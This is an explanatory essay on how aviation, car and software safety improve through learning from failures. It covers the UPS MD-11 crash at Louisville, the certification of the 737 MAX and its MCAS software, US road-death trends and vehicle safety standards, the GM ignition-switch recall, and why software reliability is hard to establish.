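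Investigators identified the causes of the accident within a year. Twenty months after the accident, the FAA had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airliners apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and started on six more, but it had still not said whether it would require ADS-B equipment. Its administrator said the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate and the House had each passed a bill, but they had not agreed on one.

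### The bearing that Boeing misjudged

In Washington, officials failed to act on a danger they had been warned about. Before a UPS cargo jet crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, the manufacturer knew about a broken part but wrongly decided it was harmless. The MD-11's left engine tore off during takeoff. The aircraft never rose more than about 30 feet above the ground and crashed into an industrial area 22 seconds later, killing three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

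A structure called a pylon holds each engine under the wing. At the back of the pylon, two side-by-side metal lugs grip a steel bearing that connects them to the wing. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks all the way around a groove inside the bearing's outer ring, which had split in two. A split ring can load the lugs unevenly and crack them, and both lugs broke on the aircraft under investigation.

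Boeing, which bought the MD-11's maker in 1997, had thought this could not happen because its engineers expected one lug to hold if the other failed. Flying's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* reports that the design did not account for the whole pylon coming off. A backup works well only if the two parts fail independently. If each lug had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 100 million. But one broken bearing could damage both lugs, so the chance of both failing was much higher than that.

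An NTSB hearing in May 2026 examined what people had known before the UPS accident. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) lists ten earlier bearing failures. In the first, in 2002, the ring broke and a lug bent. In September 2007, mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety review board concluded that this was "not a safety issue".

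Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove. It recommended the new part to airlines in a service letter in 2008 and sent another service letter in 2011, after more failures. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information, and airlines did not have to follow them. UPS decided that it did not have to act on either letter. A mechanic at the contractor that maintained UPS's MD-11s told investigators that he or she had never heard of the 2011 letter, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

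Neither Boeing nor the FAA received reports of all ten failures. Airlines or mechanics reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and they reported one, on a FedEx aircraft in 2022, to neither. Boeing no longer had its analysis of the 2002 case, so its representatives could not explain the reasoning. The former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the original manufacturer had warned in a 1980 bulletin about the DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, that the failure of this kind of bearing ring was a "safety of flight condition."

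The mistaken judgment also weakened later checks. In 2014 Boeing asked to raise the limit for the first advanced inspection of the lugs and other parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA, which relied heavily on Boeing's analysis, agreed. The new limit was almost five times the age at which mechanics had found the cracked lug in 2007.

UPS blames Boeing for telling it that the bearing's failure would not endanger a flight. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reported that Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. NTSB member John DeLeeuw told the hearing, "We had something here, we just didn't do anything about it", according to Air Data News. The NTSB may yet weigh the responsibility differently in its final report, which was not expected before late 2026 or early 2027.

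The warning that looks obvious in hindsight arrived among many others. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half describe potential safety problems, and only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory orders. Even reading every report would not have been enough, because those that reached the FAA didn't mention the cracked lug. An inspection would have revealed more. When UPS examined its other 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken bearing rings on three.

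## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about changing a proven design?

The MD-11 that crashed at Louisville was a derivative design, which is a changed version of an approved product. Regulators approve derivatives mainly by reviewing the changes. Boeing's 737 MAX was also a derivative, the twelfth of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The older 737s had a long and mostly good safety record, but that record provided little information about the new software that brought down both aircraft.

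### What a changed aircraft has to prove

The FAA approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can usually ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, it has to apply for a new one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would need to check practically the whole aircraft again.

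An amended design doesn't have to meet every current safety standard, and those standards have grown much stricter since 1967. The changed product rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, applies the latest standards to whatever the manufacturer changes and to anything the changes affect. The rest of the aircraft keeps its old approval. Even a changed part is sometimes allowed to meet an older standard instead, if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, or that meeting the new standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

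It makes sense to let old parts keep their approval because years of safe service are evidence of safety. Suppose a valve has worked on 100 million flights without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in 100 million, a run that good would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the rate is probably lower. If a new valve, designed to be better, passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the same reasoning shows only that it probably fails less than 3 times in 10,000. The new valve may well be safer, but nobody will have comparable evidence for years. Requiring manufacturers to redesign everything would discard a lot of knowledge.

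Manufacturers and airlines also have commercial reasons to prefer derivatives. The manufacturer saves years of work, and the airline can keep many of its tools, spare parts and procedures. Most importantly, its pilots can move between the old and new versions with little extra training. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to qualify on the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

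### New engines on a low aircraft

Boeing had been planning an entirely new airliner. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus A320s, some with more efficient engines. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

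The new engines were larger and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, and lengthened the nose landing gear by about eight inches. At a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine casings in their new position produced lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and tended to push the nose up further. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Regulations require the pilot to feel steadily more resistance in the control column as an aircraft approaches a stall, but on the MAX the resistance faded.

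Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

The paper Boeing gave the FAA in 2012 listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737 and mentioned MCAS only briefly. The FAA ruled that the MAX as a whole was significantly changed, so the latest standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. One exception concerned the system that warns the crew about faults. Since 1982 most new airliners had come with a central display that helps pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. The 737 had no such display, and in a 2012 presentation Boeing staff acknowledged that its existing alerts would not meet the current rule. They planned to argue that the cost of complying was out of proportion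 to the safety gained, and asked the finance department to help structure their "cost story". The FAA accepted the argument and granted the exception.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for an unusual manoeuvre, a steep, tightening turn at high speed, which test pilots fly but airline pilots hardly ever do. In 2016, after test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case:

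| | First version | Version in service |
|---|---|---|
| Where it worked | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack and strong g-forces | High angle of attack alone |
| Most it could move the stabilizer each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Engineers let the stabilizer move further because control surfaces have less effect in slow air, and they removed the g-force condition because an aircraft can stall at low speed without strong g-forces. But that condition had also been a safeguard, because a faulty angle-of-attack reading could not trigger the first version of MCAS on its own. The final version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. The sensor is a small vane outside the nose, where birds and ground equipment can damage it. If it stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down for about ten seconds. Pilots could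 stop it with the switches on their control columns, but it would start again five seconds after they let go. Two uncorrected pushes would move the stabilizer about as far as it could go.

An earlier MCAS, on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker, used two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review by NASA and regulators from ten jurisdictions, found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they suited the MAX. It also found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS became more aggressive.

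Those assessments depended heavily on Boeing's assumption, which FAA guidance allowed, that a crew would recognize an unwanted MCAS push and start correcting it within about four seconds. Boeing therefore classified a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, one that destroys the aircraft, must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

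The lower classification was safe only if pilots almost always responded quickly enough. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in a hundred responds too slowly. MCAS would then cause an average of one crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

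Boeing also made it harder for airline pilots to respond well by not telling them that MCAS existed. In 2013 its staff discussed how describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA group that decides on training agreed, without knowing that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived that group. A jury later acquitted one, and prosecutors never charged the other.

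Many pilots had years of experience on older 737s, where pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor from pushing the nose down. On the MAX, this habit did not stop MCAS, because Boeing had to disable that feature whenever MCAS was operating. Otherwise, a pilot pulling up into a stall would have switched off the system meant to prevent it.

### Two crashes in five months

The first warning was a near miss. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Bali with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, eventually cut electric power to the stabilizer and flew on to Jakarta. But their maintenance report left out the steps they had taken to regain control, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service without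 finding the fault.

The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days, and Boeing and the FAA soon understood how a bad sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The order did not mention MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines three days later, and pilots were furious to learn of it that way. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

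An FAA analysis dated 3 December 2018 predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not corrected. The FAA expected the fleet to reach some 4,800 aircraft. The public learned of the analysis a year later, when the House committee released it at a hearing.

That estimate alone doesn't show that officials should have grounded the MAX at once, because fifteen crashes spread over several decades is a low risk for any few months, especially with a small fleet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate comes to about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 were flying that winter, so at that rate the chance of a crash between the analysis and the following March was about 1 in 100. An official who trusted the figure could reasonably have believed that the new instructions would protect passengers until Boeing finished the software.

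The weakness was the FAA's assumption, carried over from before the accident, that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By December, investigators knew of two crews who had faced a false MCAS activation. One had crashed, and the other had an extra pilot to help. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2 percent. Two cases are a tiny sample, and the Lion Air crews had not received the new instructions, but officials should still have doubted the assumption.

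On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed almost immediately after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the electric power to the stabilizer, as the FAA had instructed. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer manually. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

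Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor reading. The NTSB, which also criticized the Ethiopian report for saying too little about the crew's performance, thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Either way, the two crashes seem to have started with different sensor faults. Better sensor repairs might have saved the Lion Air flight, but the Ethiopian crash shows why Boeing had to change how MCAS responded to a bad reading.

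China grounded the MAX the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, by which time 387 of the aircraft had entered service worldwide. They had made roughly half a million flights, with one fatal crash per 250,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave the worldwide average for the previous five years as one per 2.5 to 3 million.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the failure-learning loop worked until it came to the fix. Boeing and the FAA quickly learned how the crash had happened, but the temporary fix they sent out relied on pilots to do what the first crew had failed to do, and it left the dangerous software in place. De Havilland had returned the Comet to service in 1954 because it thought it had covered the likely causes. Boeing and the FAA knew much more about the cause of the first MAX crash, but they were too confident that a warning would be enough.

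### Was the approval process to blame?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The process worked well for individual changes, but it did not adequately address how changes add up, how systems interact and how people respond to them. A reviewer could check the engines, the sensor and the software separately without considering what a pilot would face if the sensor failed. The panel recommended that regulators examine how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

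They did not object to delegation, the long-standing practice of letting a manufacturer's employees do some of the regulator's checking. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, and some of the employees doing the checking had reportedly faced undue pressure. The House committee was harsher, accusing the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". It argued that the rules needed repair if an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

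A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether Boeing would have built a safer aircraft if the 737 MAX had needed a new type certificate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, all of them said no. The Boeing 787 gives some support to their view. It was an entirely new design, but regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery failures, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight in that case too. But a new certificate would have made it much harder for Boeing to keep the 737's old alerting system, which some experts think added to the pilots' confusion. The special committee also accepted that the FAA should look more closely at the combined effect of many changes.

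### The 2020 reform

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. In the revised software, MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and weakly enough that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it cannot delegate work on a critical new feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Congress also told the FAA to reconsider the changed product rule. As of August 2026, the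 rule's text still had exceptions for standards that would add little to safety or be impractical to meet.

The act also gave manufacturers two years to win approval for any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing missed that deadline with two more versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Congress changed the law in 2022 to let them keep the older system and, in exchange, required two improvements on every MAX. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists these as a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings and a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other measurements. With only two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, and the calculated value helps identify the faulty one. According to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After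 Years of Delays*, the system blocks or replaces the bad reading and alerts the pilots to the failed sensor.

Both versions won approval in 2026. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August after requiring changes to its flight-control software, its alerts and its engine anti-ice system. The redesigned anti-ice system keeps the engine inlet from overheating, which could weaken the structure around it (FAA, 2026). Until Boeing had a permanent fix, pilots of the earlier versions had to remember to switch the old system off within five minutes in dry air, so the FAA again relied on crews to make up for a weakness in the design.

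The MAX 10's approval followed on 20 October, more than five years after its first flight. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was the first airliner to go through the full safety and human-factors assessments of the 2020 act. WestJet is due to receive the first one in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026). The approval also set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027 every newly built MAX must have the two improvements, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them. The 2029 deadline falls eleven years after the Lion Air crash, though the more urgent correction to MCAS reached the fleet much sooner.

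Since 20 July 2026, the FAA has again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new MAX aircraft, returning some of the authority it took away in 2019. For eight months, Boeing and the FAA had taken turns issuing the certificates, and the FAA (2026) said that the two had found comparable production quality. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing can check whether an aircraft matches its approved design, but not that the design is safe. MCAS relied on a single sensor by design, so checking a finished aircraft against that design would not have revealed the danger.

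### When a service record stops being evidence

The angle-of-attack sensor is the clearest example of what went wrong with the reasoning. Similar sensors had flown for decades on older 737s, where a bad reading caused false warnings and confusing instruments that pilots could usually manage. On the MAX, the same bad reading could make the aircraft push its nose down repeatedly. Engineers could still use the sensors' record to estimate how often they would fail, but not how much harm a failure would do.

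A part's service record is therefore evidence about how it performs in a particular role. The record loses much of its value when a new system depends on the part, when the part works under conditions it rarely met before, or when the people who used to catch its failures no longer know what to expect. The designers of the Dee Bridge made a similar mistake when they relied on the success of shorter spans. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the old record still applies. MCAS was a small piece of software among 201 listed changes, yet it caused trouble that the longer landing gear did not. Engineers have to trace what depends on each change, and so does anyone who treats a new AI model as a modest update of the last one.

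The MAX also could not have built up a convincing record of its own in so short a time. Half a million flights without a fatal crash would have shown only that its fatal crash rate was probably below 6 per million flights, a limit about fifteen times the worldwide average. To show that it was probably at least as safe as the average airliner, the MAX would have needed about 8 million flights without a fatal crash. Until then, passengers had to rely on how well Boeing and the FAA had analysed and tested the changes.

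## How did cars become safer?

The 737 MAX could not fly enough in five months to show how safe it was. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so the risk on their roads is much easier to measure. With about 40,000 deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by only half a percent. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), except for the 2025 estimate. That comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars.

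| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 3.43 |
| 1985 | 43,825 | 2.47 |
| 1995 | 41,817 | 1.73 |
| 2005 | 43,510 | 1.46 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

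NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates the rate at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

The American road death rate per mile fell by 78 percent between 1920 and 1966, before federal safety standards for new cars existed, and by 80 percent in the 59 years after that. Aviation improved faster. Barnett found that flying became 39 times safer over half a century, while American roads became about 3.3 times safer per mile in the same period.

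Other rich countries have reduced road deaths more than the United States. In 1970, about 6 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on British roads, compared with 4.85 on American roads. In the year to June 2025, the British rate was 0.46, according to *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates*. Britain's roads had become about 13 times safer, and America's between four and five times. The gap has also grown recently. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that road deaths per person rose by 22.5 percent in the United States between 2013 and 2022, while the median change in 27 other rich countries was a fall of 19.4 percent.

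The US National Academies found that road deaths fell in its benchmark countries because each kilometre driven became safer, not because people drove less. Car makers sell much the same safety technology in the US and Europe, so most of the difference probably comes from speed, drink-driving, seat belt use and roads, although Americans also drive larger vehicles.

### Why one crash teaches little

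An air crash investigator may spend a year on a single accident. American police record around 6 million road crashes a year, and most involve ordinary factors such as a wet bend, a tired driver or a worn tyre. An investigator who studied one of these crashes closely could list five things that might have prevented it, but not tell which matters most across the country. Researchers learn that by comparing thousands of crashes, including those that people survived.

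Crash data that leaves out survivors can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 people are in severe crashes, and 800 of them are wearing seat belts. If 10 percent of the people with belts die and 20 percent of those without belts die, the deaths number 80 and 40. Two-thirds of the dead wore belts, even though belts halved the risk of death.

For the first half of the twentieth century, hardly anyone made such comparisons. Police, car makers and safety campaigners mostly blamed drivers, whom they called "the nut behind the wheel", and relied on driver education and traffic enforcement. Drivers do make mistakes before most crashes, but it may be easier to change the car than the driver. In the 1950s, researchers at Cornell University collected records of how people were injured in car crashes and found that those thrown out of the car were much more likely to die. Stronger door latches could keep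 people inside, regardless of who caused the crash.

### Haddon, Nader and the laws of 1966

William Haddon, a physician at New York State's health department, studied crashes the way epidemiologists study disease. In one study, he and a colleague compared the blood alcohol levels of drivers killed in New York City with those of drivers passing the same places at the same time of day. Alcohol was more common among the dead drivers, and the matched comparison showed that this was not just because they drove at night.

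Haddon pointed out that what injures people in a crash is energy, delivered faster than the body can bear. He divided a crash into the time before, during and after the impact, and later crossed these phases with the people, the vehicle and the surroundings to make a grid. Some typical entries are:

| | People | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Driving sober | Good brakes | A well-lit road |
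| During | Wearing a belt | A steering column that gives way | Guardrails |
| After | Good general health | A fuel tank that doesn't leak | A fast ambulance |

Driver education covers only one of the nine boxes. The grid makes the others easier to notice, though it doesn't show which measure would save the most lives for the money. Medical care, for example, can prevent only some deaths, because almost half of the people who die in crashes are dead at the scene, according to Science Serving Society, the website of the safety researcher Leonard Evans.

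Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, drew public attention to how car design contributed to crashes and injuries in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He accused manufacturers of neglecting known ways to protect people in the "second collision", when the occupants hit the inside of the car. His best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for loss of control. NHTSA later concluded that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. General Motors (GM) hired detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

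By then deaths had risen 40 percent in five years. That September Congress passed two laws that set up federal safety standards for vehicles and for state highway safety programmes, as *The Global Burden of Road Injury* recounts. Haddon was the first head of the agency that later became NHTSA. The first vehicle standards took effect in January 1968.

The government also needed better data, so in 1975 it began an annual census of road deaths, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (IIHS, 2026), from the insurers' research institute that Haddon ran after leaving government. The census, now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, covers every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days. It records the kind of crash, the vehicle, the road and the driver, so researchers can study questions that nobody had thought of when the crash happened.

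### Counting people who did not die

NHTSA used the census to estimate how many lives safer cars had saved. Somebody saved by a seat belt doesn't appear in a list of deaths, so Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, inferred the number of people saved from the effectiveness of each device. NHTSA had measured that effectiveness in dozens of earlier studies, typically by comparing cars built just before and just after a model received the device.

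Kahane's example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards, without belts. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, leaving 879. Belts prevent 42 percent of those, leaving 510, and air bags prevent 25.3 percent of the remainder, leaving 381. Working backwards, Kahane inferred that for every 381 deaths in the census among belted drivers in modern cars, the three devices had saved another 619 people.

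Kahane called this "a leap of faith" to the extent that nobody can identify the people saved. He estimated that there were 613,501 of them between 1960 and 2012:

| Technology | Lives saved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7% |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% |
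| Side protection, including side air bags | 32,288 | 5% |
| Everything else | 52,041 | 8% |

The estimated total is more reliable than the share credited to each technology. If a seat belt and an air bag together save someone, the credit each one gets depends on which the model removes first. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* has since raised the total, estimating that NHTSA's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented, even without counting the injuries prevented. NHTSA is evaluating its own rules, but others can inspect its method.

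The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane estimated that safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have cut the risk to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and that all other causes alone would have cut it to 43 percent. Together they cut it to 19 percent (0.44 × 0.43). The other causes include interstate highways, drink-driving laws, better emergency medicine, and a population with fewer young drivers.

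Between 1966 and 1975, just after the new laws, the overall death rate per mile fell by 38 percent. Much of that fall came because the baby boomers were growing out of their most dangerous years as drivers, new interstates were opening, and the energy crisis brought a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The vehicle standards had a limited effect at first because many older cars were still on the road. In 1975, vehicle technology was preventing only about 9 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks.

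Vehicle safety improved most between 1984 and 1988, when the estimated number of lives saved each year rose from under 5,000 to over 11,000. The increase came from more people wearing seat belts, not from a new invention. Cars had had belts for years, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Millions more people buckled up after states began requiring it, starting with New York.

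### How stability control became compulsory

Electronic stability control (ESC) moved more directly from research to regulation. ESC detects when a car is skidding away from the direction the driver is steering, and brakes individual wheels to correct its course. Engineers developed it from what they knew about skidding, and manufacturers began selling it in expensive cars in 1995.

Researchers then had to find out whether electronic stability control (ESC) worked on real roads with ordinary drivers. They compared the same model before and after it received ESC, because expensive cars were more likely to have ESC and the people who buy them may drive differently. To estimate how much the cars were driven, they counted crashes that ESC could not affect, such as being hit while standing still.

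Suppose the older version of a car, without ESC, had 200 skidding crashes and 400 crashes of a kind ESC doesn't affect, while the newer version, with ESC, had 90 and 300. The ratio of skidding crashes to the others falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so ESC seems to prevent 40 percent of skidding crashes. Comparing only the skidding crashes would give 55 percent, which is too high because the newer version had also spent less time on the road.

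In 2004 NHTSA researchers reported that electronic stability control (ESC) had cut single-vehicle crashes by about a third in cars and by two-thirds in sport utility vehicles. In 2007 the agency issued a rule requiring ESC. In the rule's main test, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other while the car is traveling at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering stops, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate.

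All new cars had electronic stability control (ESC) by 2012, seventeen years after it went on sale. But Kahane found that only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it that year, when it saved an estimated 1,362 lives. Many older cars without it were still in use. Californian buildings also improve slowly because old ones stay in use, though people replace cars much sooner than buildings.

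### Do drivers use up the safety?

To calculate the total, Kahane assumed that people would have driven the same way without the new devices. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that better-protected drivers have less to lose from driving fast, so some will take more risks, and pedestrians may be harmed as a result. This effect is called risk compensation. Peltzman used trends from before the 1966 laws to predict the death rate up to 1972, and found that total deaths were no lower than predicted. Drivers and passengers seemed to be safer, but more pedestrians were dying.

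The objection applies to Kahane's method. If seat belts made people crash more often, he would count the lives belts saved in the extra crashes without subtracting the deaths those crashes caused.

But Peltzman looked for a benefit too early. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology prevented only about 5 percent of potential deaths in cars and light trucks in 1972. A forecast of the national death rate can easily be wrong by that much, especially when millions of teenagers are starting to drive.

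The seat belt laws of the 1980s provided a better test of whether belts make people drive more dangerously, because states passed them at different times. If drivers had offset most of the protection by taking more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use did not significantly increase those deaths, and that it reduced deaths inside cars, though by less than the government had assumed.

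The evidence for Peltzman's idea is stronger for antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. In an experiment in Munich, taxi drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. Kahane did not count antilock brakes because NHTSA had not found that they reduced deaths by a statistically significant amount. Drivers can feel better brakes every day but don't notice an air bag until a crash, which may be why they adapt more to the brakes. Compensation therefore seems real but usually partial, and regulators have to measure it for each device.

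### The switch that GM could not see

Statistics work well for studying common dangers or devices that millions of people use, but much less well for finding a rare defect in one car model. American law deals with such defects through recalls, in which the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and repair it for free.

In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch for several small cars although it turned more easily than the specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position. This stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and air bags, so the switch could cause a crash in which the air bags would not deploy.

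GM heard about the stalling by 2004. Its engineers classed it as an inconvenience because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. In 2005 the company told dealers to suggest lighter key rings. GM employees investigating why air bags had failed to inflate took years to connect the two problems. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor GM later hired to investigate, found that the engineers had not understood how their car worked.

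In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one but left the part number unchanged. The stronger switch protected new customers, but investigators who saw that the failures were concentrated in older cars could not tell from the records that the switch had changed. That evidence would have protected existing customers.

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the ignition switch's position to the air bags' failure to inflate. NHTSA considered a formal investigation that year but decided the data showed no trend. Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, and an engineer working for her family later took apart old and new switches and found the difference between them. GM began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

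About 330,000 people died on American roads between 2005 and 2013. Even if all 124 deaths fell in those years, they would be about one in 2,700 road deaths, and many would have looked like ordinary crashes in which a driver ran off the road. To find the cause, someone had to examine a single car as closely as the NTSB examines an aircraft. NHTSA has struggled with this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in the agency's defect investigations in both 2015 and 2018.

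Many cars go unrepaired even after a recall. An airline has to obey an FAA order, but a car owner can ignore a recall letter, and a second owner may never receive one. American estimates usually put the unrepaired share between a quarter and a third, though some of those cars may be repaired later, since manufacturers normally report repairs for only a year and a half. If a quarter of the cars in a recall as large as GM's went unrepaired, 650,000 defective cars would remain in use.

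## Does software become safe by being patched?

Patching makes programs much more reliable, especially early in their lives. A company that delivers software over the internet can replace most copies within hours and collect an automatic report whenever one crashes, whereas many recalled cars go unrepaired. Software therefore seems better suited than physical products to learning from failures. But patching works best on faults that show up often, and even a very rare fault matters where a failure could kill hundreds of people.

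### Why a program is not like a boiler

Software doesn't wear out as boilers and bridges do. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program's faults are there from the start. A fault causes a failure only when the program runs in a situation that exposes it. For example, a calendar program that mishandles 29 February can work for almost four years and then fail on every computer on the same day.

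Every copy of a program is identical, so an engineer who diagnoses a failure in one copy has found the fault in all of them. But the same fault can make every copy fail at once.

Software also lacks the kind of safety margin that thick plate gives a boiler. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers usually rely on continuity, meaning that similar conditions produce similar results. A beam that holds 12 tons will also hold 11, but a program that correctly handles the numbers 10 and 12 may still fail on 11.

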